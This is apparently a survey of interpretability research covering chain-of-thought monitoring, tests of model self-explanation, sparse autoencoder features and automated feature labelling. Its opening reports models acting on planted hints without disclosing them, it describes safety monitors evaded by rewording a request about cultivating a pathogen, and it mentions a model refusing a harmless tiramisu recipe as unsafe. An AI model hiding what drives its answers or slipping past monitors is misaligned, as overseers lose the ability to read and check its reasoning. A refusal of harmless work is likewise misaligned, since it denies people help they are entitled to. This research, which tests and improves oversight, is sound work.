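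Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment with eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a tag. A complex hint might be the expression (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. The model has to add 23 and 3 to get 26, divide by 4 to get a remainder of 2, and convert that to option C. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would predict, and many did so without disclosing it. For GPT-5.5, undisclosed use was 38 percentage points above the baseline with simple hints and 5 points above it with complex hints. Most other models were close to the baseline with complex hints.

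This supports the argument, but a model may also have ignored a complex hint because working out the hint made the model less likely to cheat. Which tasks require writing also depends on the model. Most of the models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, while Opus 4.8 barely needed them. Models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. This helps anyone reading the reasoning today, but it is easier to train a model out of this habit than out of writing steps it needs.

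Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a gap in the argument. They had models diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records, and kept the cases in which a model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model was right. The share of correct answers that must have depended on the detail is at least

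$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

where the two probabilities are the chances of a correct diagnosis with and without it. If they are 50% and 40%, $R$ is 0.2. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the average was 19% for sex and 24% for a field called "query on thyroxine". The model almost never used either one in its stated reasoning, although it often repeated the patient's details at the start.

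These details must have influenced the model's reasoning while it was writing about other things. When Bürger and colleagues inserted them only after the model had reasoned its way to an answer, the effect was 7% of its full size for sex and 14% for thyroxine. Decoding (X + D) mod 4 requires steps about the hint itself, whereas a patient's sex can influence steps about hormone levels without needing steps of its own. A chain of thought is therefore most informative about an influence when the model needs written steps to process it.

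### What a claim about self-explanation would have to survive

Self-reports are harder to test because no later answer depends on them. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks what evidence would show that a model reuses the cause of its answer when it explains that answer. Leaving the cause out of the explanation is not enough to show that the model didn't reuse it, since the cause could shape the explanation without being mentioned.

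The proposed standard starts with a cause that the researcher controls. Eftekharizadeh told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet when asked why, the models credited the expert in between 0.4% and 6.4% of cases. The next step is to change the internal trace of the expert's opinion and see whether the explanation shifts, with the answer held fixed. A claim of reuse then has to meet several conditions:

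1. The researcher fixes the method, the place to intervene and the pass mark before looking at the test data.
2. The intervention has an effect that is distinguishable from zero.
3. A null intervention, which the researcher builds in the same way but with the labels for the expert's choice scrambled, produces clearly less than half of that effect.
4. The null intervention's own effect is small compared with that of actually changing the expert's choice in the prompt.
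5. The real and null interventions alter the activations by similar amounts, or the researcher reports the difference as a rival explanation.

An intervention that fails shows only that reuse is "not established", because the model might use another route.

In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in activation space that recovered the expert's choice almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). Erasing it shifted the explanation more than erasing a random direction did, but erasing a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same shift. Many researchers would have accepted the random-direction comparison alone as evidence of reuse. Erasing the original direction also had only about 0.3% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt.

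One other model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the numerical criteria on one of the measures, but the real intervention had changed its activations about three times as much as the scrambled one. So far, the standard has ruled out weak evidence, but nobody yet knows how well it works for a self-report that does draw on the cause of the answer, because Eftekharizadeh's experiments did not produce a clear example.

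## Dividing activations into features

Eftekharizadeh needed labelled examples to search the activations for one known fact, the expert's choice. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features without labels, by rebuilding activations, and researchers then look at what each feature responds to. The list depends partly on several decisions by the designer and on the random numbers that training starts from, so it is not purely an inventory of the model's own categories, though it can look like one because nobody specifies the concepts in advance.

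### How a sparse autoencoder works

In Gemma-2-2B, the residual stream at each token is a list of 2,304 numbers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders to rebuild these lists from 73,728 entries, with between 80 and 320 of them active at a time. The encoder first turns the activation $x$ into a list of entries $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

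Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives one entry a score for the activation, $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the scores, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_j$ is how active that feature is. The rebuilt activation is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions. In the standard version, training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

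$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|\Big]$$

The squared term is the error in rebuilding the activation, and the sum penalises activity. The designer chooses $\lambda$ to set how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. The designer also fixes the length of every $d_j$ at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the entries.

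This loss doesn't refer to meaning, but the superposition hypothesis gives a reason to hope that minimizing it will find the model's features. If an activation is the sum of a few of those features, then rebuilding it from them should give the lowest loss.

### What the designer decides

The designer chooses the number of entries in the dictionary, which affects how finely features split. A single feature for mathematics in a small dictionary may split into separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024, *A is for Absorption*).

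The limit on how many features can be active at once also affects which inputs activate a feature. Chanin and colleagues looked for features that detect a word's first letter. In dictionaries that allowed few active features, the best feature for a letter was seldom active on words starting with other letters, but it was also inactive on many words starting with its own. In dictionaries that allowed more, the best feature was active on most words starting with its letter, but also on others.

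Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of autoencoder on activations from three models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Five million tokens were often enough to reconstruct activations almost as well as the full set, but the learned features still changed with more data. For one type on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of the features learned from 50 million.

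When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations for variety instead of at random, the features were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but the autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately.

An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well and still learn the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each example by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder on these examples, all with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

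When some directions were much more common than others, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each activation, recovered 43% of the true directions. The other types recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, which applies the same limit across a whole batch of activations, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions.

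Korznikov and colleagues expect real activations to be harder to divide into features than artificial ones, because real features are correlated. But the artificial activations may have been harder in one respect, because the number of active directions was 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with 3% to 14% in the Gemma autoencoders.

### The geometry built into each encoder

The type of encoder limits the shape of the region in which a feature can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives these shapes for the three most common encoder types and introduces a fourth type, SpaDE.

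| Encoder | Which entries become zero | Where a feature can be active | What this requires of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those with negative scores | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Those with scores below a learned threshold | On one side of a flat boundary | The same as for ReLU |
| TopK | All but the $k$ highest | In wedges that spread out from the origin | Concepts lie at different angles and vary in equally many dimensions |
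| SpaDE | Those for points too far from the activation | In an area around a learned point | Concepts lie some distance apart |

Suppose activations for three concepts lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, which can cross that line at most once. The boundary can separate the nearest or the farthest concept from the other two, but no ReLU feature can be active for the middle concept alone.

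TopK has a different problem with this example. If we ignore the constant $b_{\text{enc}}$, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so all three concepts activate the same features. TopK also allows the same number of active features for every activation, however complicated the concept, but concepts in real models do seem to differ in complexity. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that some models represent truth along a single direction but arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

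They first tested the predictions on artificial data. They placed clusters of points in a plane, some far from the origin, where a flat boundary could isolate them, and others closer in, where it could not. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active for every point in a cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate and at most 0.5 on one it could not. TopK had moderate scores on both.

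Another experiment used five clusters, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK accounted for 80% of the variation in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other encoders could use more features for clusters with more dimensions.

SpaDE measures the squared distance from the activation to each of a set of learned points $w_i$, and converts the distances into entries:

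$$z = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \lVert x - w_i\rVert^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how quickly activity falls with distance. Sparsemax shifts all the scores by the same amount and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the shift so that the entries add up to 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2, the entries are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the middle distance is 1.5 instead, they are 1, 0 and 0, so the number of active features can vary.

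SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. Its best features also matched the parts of speech perfectly in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, and a few of the ten categories in an image model. But SpaDE can split one concept into several, as it did with one of the clusters. The experiments also used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be French, sarcastic and about Texas at once. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting an encoder to the data, not as the best choice everywhere. Fitting an encoder this way requires some idea of how a model arranges its concepts, which is part of what people hope to learn from the autoencoder.

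### Splitting and absorption

Spelling is a convenient test because it is clear which words start with a given letter. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and examined its activations using Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders. One autoencoder had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a small l. This kind of feature splitting does little harm, since someone who wants all the L words can combine the two features.

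In another dictionary, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most of them, but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe to find the direction that represents an initial S. Feature 1085 was about a fifth as closely aligned with that direction as feature 6510, but it was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 usually was on S words. It therefore contributed a similar amount along that direction.

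Setting feature 1085 to zero made the model much less likely to give S as the first letter. Once Chanin and colleagues had removed the S direction from the feature, setting the remainder to zero had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the S direction for "short" even though the feature that appeared to stand for S was inactive, a pattern they call absorption.

The penalty on activity explains why it happens. Suppose the model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, $s$ for an initial S and $t$ for the word "short". The activation for "short" is $s + t$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction can rebuild it perfectly with both features at strength 1, for a total activity of 2.

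If the feature for "short" is replaced with one that points along $s + t$, the new feature needs a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to rebuild the same activation, because its direction must have length 1. The S feature can then stay off, and the total activity falls from 2 to 1.41 with no loss of accuracy. The total activity for other S words stays the same. Training therefore favours a feature that means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

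Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, absorption affected just that pair. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger and sparser autoencoders showed more of it.

*SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, measures absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not reliably reduce it. Absorption is a problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, because a feature for deception could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have features of their own.

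### Different seeds, different features

Training starts from random numbers, and a number called the seed determines what they are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries by pairing the features of one with those of the other, one to one, so that the average similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's directions. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160m shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

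Training more dictionaries produced matches for some of the remaining features, but not all. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Features that recurred were easier to describe on average, but some that appeared only once were also clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher with a single dictionary could therefore miss many features that make sense.

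These percentages depend on the method. Smaller dictionaries and longer training gave more overlap, and ReLU autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier researchers found that over 90% of features recurred in small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

### Readable features in random networks

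People often trust a feature because its examples have something obvious in common. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether that trust is justified. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and, as null models, on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

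In many settings, especially with larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. In a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores fell almost to chance. Much of the random copies' success therefore probably came from the words themselves, as it did for the probes on film reviews. For example, the copies had features for "trainers" and "papers".

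Most features in random networks responded to only one word or a few, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words. Some of these broader features still fitted their descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, but an average readability score cannot show how much of what the autoencoders find was learned in training.

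Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the autoencoder's decoder directions at random and trained only the encoder. In one test, they tried to change the country that Gemma associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city. The fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at most sparsity levels, and the version with random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

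A version of the autoencoder whose directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points did as well as the fully trained one, and its features were nearly as easy to describe. That range leaves room for a good deal of learning, so the wholly random version is the better null model. Training did improve on the wholly random version, but that version still scored respectably, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own directions.

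### Recovering known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested autoencoders on text with known properties. They generated more than 380,000 sentences from a grammar that controlled voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and could set how often any two of these went together. They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared several autoencoders with probes.

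The autoencoders recovered all four properties, and most of the relevant features responded to only one of them. But each property was spread over many features, and predicting it as well as possible generally took about ten of them. Probes identified the properties better than any single feature did, unless two properties almost always occurred together. TopK autoencoders and a type trained on differences between pairs of sentences did best. SpaDE, which had done well on the artificial clusters, did not do as well here.

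Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that best matched each property and set it to five times its maximum. This usually had the intended effect but also affected other properties. They measured selectivity as the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the side effects. ReLU features in Gemma averaged about 0.25, so the side effects could add up to several times the intended effect, although they were spread over at least seven categories. TopK features in Pythia were more selective, averaging 0.84 when the properties were nearly independent. Five times the maximum is a large change, and a smaller one might have had fewer side effects.

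Changing two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other. Both could still influence the same property. A feature that responds only to positive sentiment may therefore be a poor way to control sentiment alone.

### Paraphrases and certified bounds

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether the most active features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. They tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders (which use features to imitate an MLP's output). In their main example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for that sense of "culture". When they replace a word with a synonym, the most active features concern workplace culture instead, and a safety monitor that relied on them would let the request through.

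They compared the 20 most active features before and after the change, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The table gives this ratio averaged across layers. A value of 1 would mean the lists were identical.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rewording | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
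| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | Not reported | Not reported |

A score of 0.37 means the lists share about 11 of their 20 features, and 0.13 means about 5. These scores come from particular paraphrases, so others might reduce the overlap further.

To obtain a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff borrowed methods from formal verification, which proves properties of a program for every input in a given set. For each layer, they took the smallest convex region $\mathcal{H}$ that contained the activations of the paraphrases, and looked for a number $\delta$ such that

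$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert x - \text{SAE}(x)\rVert_\infty \leq \delta$$

In words, no number in the rebuilt activation may differ from its original value by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the region. The verifier proves an upper limit on the largest error, and a search for large errors gives a lower limit. For GPT-2's autoencoder, the proved upper limit at layer 1 was below 1, but both limits rose in later layers. Errors of about 1 are serious because paraphrasing changed GPT-2's activations by similar amounts.

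Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the computed range of errors. This verification-aware training cut the certified limit by about 90%. It also left only 13.9 features active on average, 81% fewer than before. Even so, they could guarantee a place on the list for only two or three of the original top 20 features. More may stay on it in practice, because the region includes mixtures of activations that no sentence produces.

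Much of the remaining change may come from the model itself. A single synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and an accurate set of features should change when the model's computation does. It would help to know the overlap for the other 79%, though a model can also reach the same prediction from different activations. The low overlap is a good reason not to rely on a short list of features as a safety check, but it does not measure how badly the autoencoder misdescribes the model.

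### Whose categories are the features?

The seed experiments are enough to rule out the idea that one dictionary lists all of a model's categories. Changing the seed replaced more than half of the features in Paulo and Belrose's main comparisons, and nobody can defend one seed over another the way a surveyor counting islands can state and defend a minimum size.

Features that change between training runs may still reflect structure in the model's activations. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that different dictionaries cover similar regions of activation space even when their individual features differ. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to rebuilding activations and fall into small groups of dimensions that recur from run to run. Similarly, two maps of a town square, one with axes running north and east and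 the other with axes along the diagonals, give every bench different coordinates but describe the same square. If unstable features are like this, the space they cover comes from the model, and the autoencoder determines how that space is divided into features.

A feature that recurs across training runs does not necessarily belong to the model, because the autoencoders may share the constraints that produced it. Every ReLU autoencoder has flat boundaries, so changing the seed will not reveal a concept that a flat boundary cannot isolate. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, which is also the same in every run. Autoencoders may even share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google used a single seed throughout Gemma Scope, which probably explains some of the similarity other researchers had found between features in neighbouring layers.

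Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree if they share the same design and kind of data, training comes close to the best solution, and there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. But which dictionary is best depends on the loss and encoder that the designer chose.

Deciding whether a category belongs to the model therefore requires evidence from outside the dictionary. In the spelling case, the researchers chose the category "starts with S" in advance and used labelled words to find its direction. The experiment on "short" showed that the model used that direction even where the autoencoder's S feature was inactive. The researchers' category described the model better than the one the autoencoder learned without labels.

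## Naming features, and whether the names fit

An autoencoder's features are numbered but not named. To label feature 6510 "starts with S", someone has to look at what activates it and choose the words. The label can be wrong even if the feature itself is sound. Autoencoders learn so many features that language models now do most of the naming. These models learned their vocabulary from human writing, so a label can import a human category even though nobody chose the feature.

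### Automated labelling

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method that later work followed, applying it to neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a label, a short description of what the passages had in common. Then, given only the label, it predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

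Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to sparse autoencoders and cut the cost of labelling a million features to about $200. Their program works in three steps:

1. It runs the model on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active.
2. It shows a language model 40 short excerpts that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and asks for a description.
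3. It gives the description and some new excerpts to a scorer, another language model, and tests whether the description helps the scorer predict the feature.

There are several ways to do the third step.

| Score | The scorer's task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's activity at every token | It is expensive, so researchers usually test few excerpts |
| Detection | Pick out the excerpts that activate the feature | A label can pass without identifying the right token |
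| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are the right ones | A label can pass by naming common tokens and ignoring their context |
| Intervention | Judge whether the label fits text that the model writes while the feature is altered | A strong enough change makes almost any feature look interpretable |

Intervention scores can identify features that the other scores miss. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple description of the input predicts when it is active. Its detection score was 0.6, only a little better than guessing.

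The label also depends on which excerpts the language model reads. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were specific but often failed when the feature was weakly active. Labels based on the whole range covered more cases but could be too vague to be useful. A researcher who also scores labels only on the strongest activations will not notice the failures on weak ones.

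### How a wrong label can score well

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The label is right about the first five, which all contain "2000", so it can make a mistake only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label will almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

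To catch such errors, Huang and colleagues took 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on sentences written to fit each label. On average, only 64% of the sentences activated the neuron, and the labels covered only half of the text that activated it. The neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on one mention of Thursday and active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Labels with higher original scores did no better on the new test.

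Another remedy is to let the labeller run experiments. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 propose several labels for a feature, write sentences to test them, and revise the labels after seeing the results. The public database Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B as detecting negative contractions with "n't". The feature turned out to be inactive on "won't" and "don't", so the final label mentioned only "can't". At the deepest layer they tested in GPT-OSS-20B, the new labels scored 0.67 for producing sentences that activated the feature, against 0.12 for Neuronpedia's. The gain in predicting activity on existing text was smaller, from 0.52 to 0.68, and each figure comes from only ten features.

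A label can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. About 82% shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were called "plural nouns". Some of this repetition is harmless, because the 101 features came from two models and many layers, and each layer might well have its own feature for plurals. But the experts also noted differences that their labels left out, such as a feature being active mainly in algebra or in several languages. McCann suggests testing a label on passages that activate its feature but not a similar one, and on passages that activate only the similar one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a related test, which also gives the scorer passages that activate only a feature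 with a similar direction.

A feature can have an accurate label and still fail to activate on text it should detect. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages resembling those that activated each feature, without using a label. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the passages that did not activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for other real examples. A label such as "harmful requests" may therefore describe everything that activates a feature and still mislead a safety team about how many harmful requests the feature will catch.

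### Patterns that come from the test material

An obvious theme in a list of passages can come from the collection they were drawn from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters pulling things out of pockets and cases. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have had good reason to choose the wrong label for the neuron.

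Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons and 82% of those for random directions in activation space, but in only 14% of lists of random sentences.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and the sentences from each dataset occupy their own region. So the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common, even if the model doesn't use that direction.

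Scores for autoencoder features also depend on the sample. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random sample, the labelling model and the wording of the label, which together affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. Average scores were fairly stable, but on three of the four measures, the ten highest-scoring features in one random sample had no reliable overlap with the ten highest in another. Someone who monitors the highest-scoring feature may therefore be choosing almost at random. Some differences between collections are legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but this can't explain differences between random samples of the same collection.

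The fuzzing test may reveal its own answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that in Neuronpedia's fuzzing data for GPT-2, the incorrect examples had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the correct ones had 1.9. A rule given the number of marks in the incorrect examples, but not the label, was right 97% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of example. Language models given the labels were right 84% of the time.

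Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that any published ranking of features was wrong. But a score of 84% means little if a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule beside each score and repeating the test with shuffled labels. In one comparison of this kind, on text without these clues, predictions based on the real labels correlated with the features' activity at 0.331, compared with 0.013 for shuffled labels, so the real labels did carry information.

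Human ratings provide another check. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with these ratings (rank correlation 0.69), although van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that verdicts based on an automated labeller's scores matched one researcher's on 38 of 40 features and another's on 37. But the researchers were judging plausibility, and a label can seem plausible to people for the same reason it misled the software.

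### Concepts chosen in advance

With a probe, the researcher names the concept before looking at the activations, so nobody has to guess what a list of passages has in common. But the probe may succeed by learning the labels itself instead of finding a distinction the model makes.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be type 3 and "run" always type 1, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model can't have learned them, so the probe's accuracy on this task reflects how well it can memorise words. Suppose a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task. A simpler probe that scored 95% on parts of speech and 70% on the control task would be better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy.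 Unlike the null models described earlier, which scramble the network and keep the real labels, a control task leaves the network intact and replaces the labels.

Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-4's labels. They trained probes to recognise text that fitted a label, using either neurons with matching labels or random neurons. On a scale from 0 to 1, a probe scored 0.60 with one matching neuron and 0.29 with one random neuron. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69, so choosing neurons by their labels made little difference.

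A probe that passes its control task shows that information is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced some neurons' values with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year and the model uses them, the answer should become 2001. Across several such tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels usually had no more effect than random ones, though number neurons were a partial exception. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. The model was using information in these layers, but the labels did not reliably identify where it was.

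### Concepts as sets of examples

Asking whether a name "fits" a feature is vague until someone says how to measure the fit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a human concept as the set $C$ of examples it applies to, and a feature as the set $N$ of examples that activate it. Precision is the share of $N$ that belongs to the concept, and recall is the share of $C$ that activates the feature. F1 combines them:

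$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|N|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|C \cap N|}{|C| + |N|}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages come from contracts, and a feature is active on 80 passages, 60 of them from contracts. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, its recall is 60/100 = 0.6, and its F1 is 120/180 ≈ 0.67. Another feature is active on 400 passages, including all 100 from contracts. It has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4. Calling either one "the contract feature" would be misleading, because the first misses 40 contract passages and the second is active mostly on other text.

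Zhang and colleagues distinguish three degrees of fit:

- Detection requires the feature to be active on every example of the concept, and allows it to be active on others.
- Separation requires it to be active on every example of the concept and on nothing else in the data.
- Approximation requires the match to hold across the whole activation space, including areas with no data, to within a chosen error.

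The broad feature in the example detects contracts but does not separate them from other passages. Suppose a third feature is active on all 100 contract passages and 200 others, and only 20 of those others also activate the broad feature. Both features are active on 120 passages, which gives an F1 of 200/220 ≈ 0.91. Two features with poor labels can therefore together make a good detector.

Combining features can also overcome some limits of flat boundaries. If a concept lies between two others on a line, two ReLU features can isolate it by each excluding one neighbour. Zhang and colleagues prove that combining features can isolate a concept only if no other data falls inside the smallest convex region around it. In an artificial example with one cluster surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with one feature to 0.887 with seven.

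Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, using the first-letter task. For each letter, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched the letter. Most were broader, and the one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing that feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. They think the features represent something like "the letter near the start". People have no word for this, but they can easily understand a description of it.

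Features can overlap well with a human annotation because of a coincidence in the data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched groups of features to human annotations and subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder. They then changed one attribute of a picture, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, and checked whether the matched features responded. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes.

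### Do people need new words?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently. If so, labelling a feature "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches their own idea of sentiment. The paper proposes inventing words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines have not learned. A useful new word would be specific enough to be informative and general enough to use often.

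In experiments with Gemma, researchers added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, using pairs of better and worse responses. One such word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. The ordinary model never met the length requirements in the test, but with the new word it often did.

Another word stood for diversity. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69% of the time, but Gemma kept choosing 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding it within 100 tries. Adding the new word made its guesses much more varied.

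With both words, the model learned something people already understood, so these experiments show that a new word can control a model, but not that the model has concepts people lack. A third experiment instead trained a word on responses that Gemma itself rated highly. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, the model was effusive. Asked for one that was "extremely not" this word, it refused, saying the recipe might be unsafe. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of response and 3.2 for the second. The result reveals something about what Gemma counts as good, but ordinary English is enough to describe it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description could often replace a new word, but they argue that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat".

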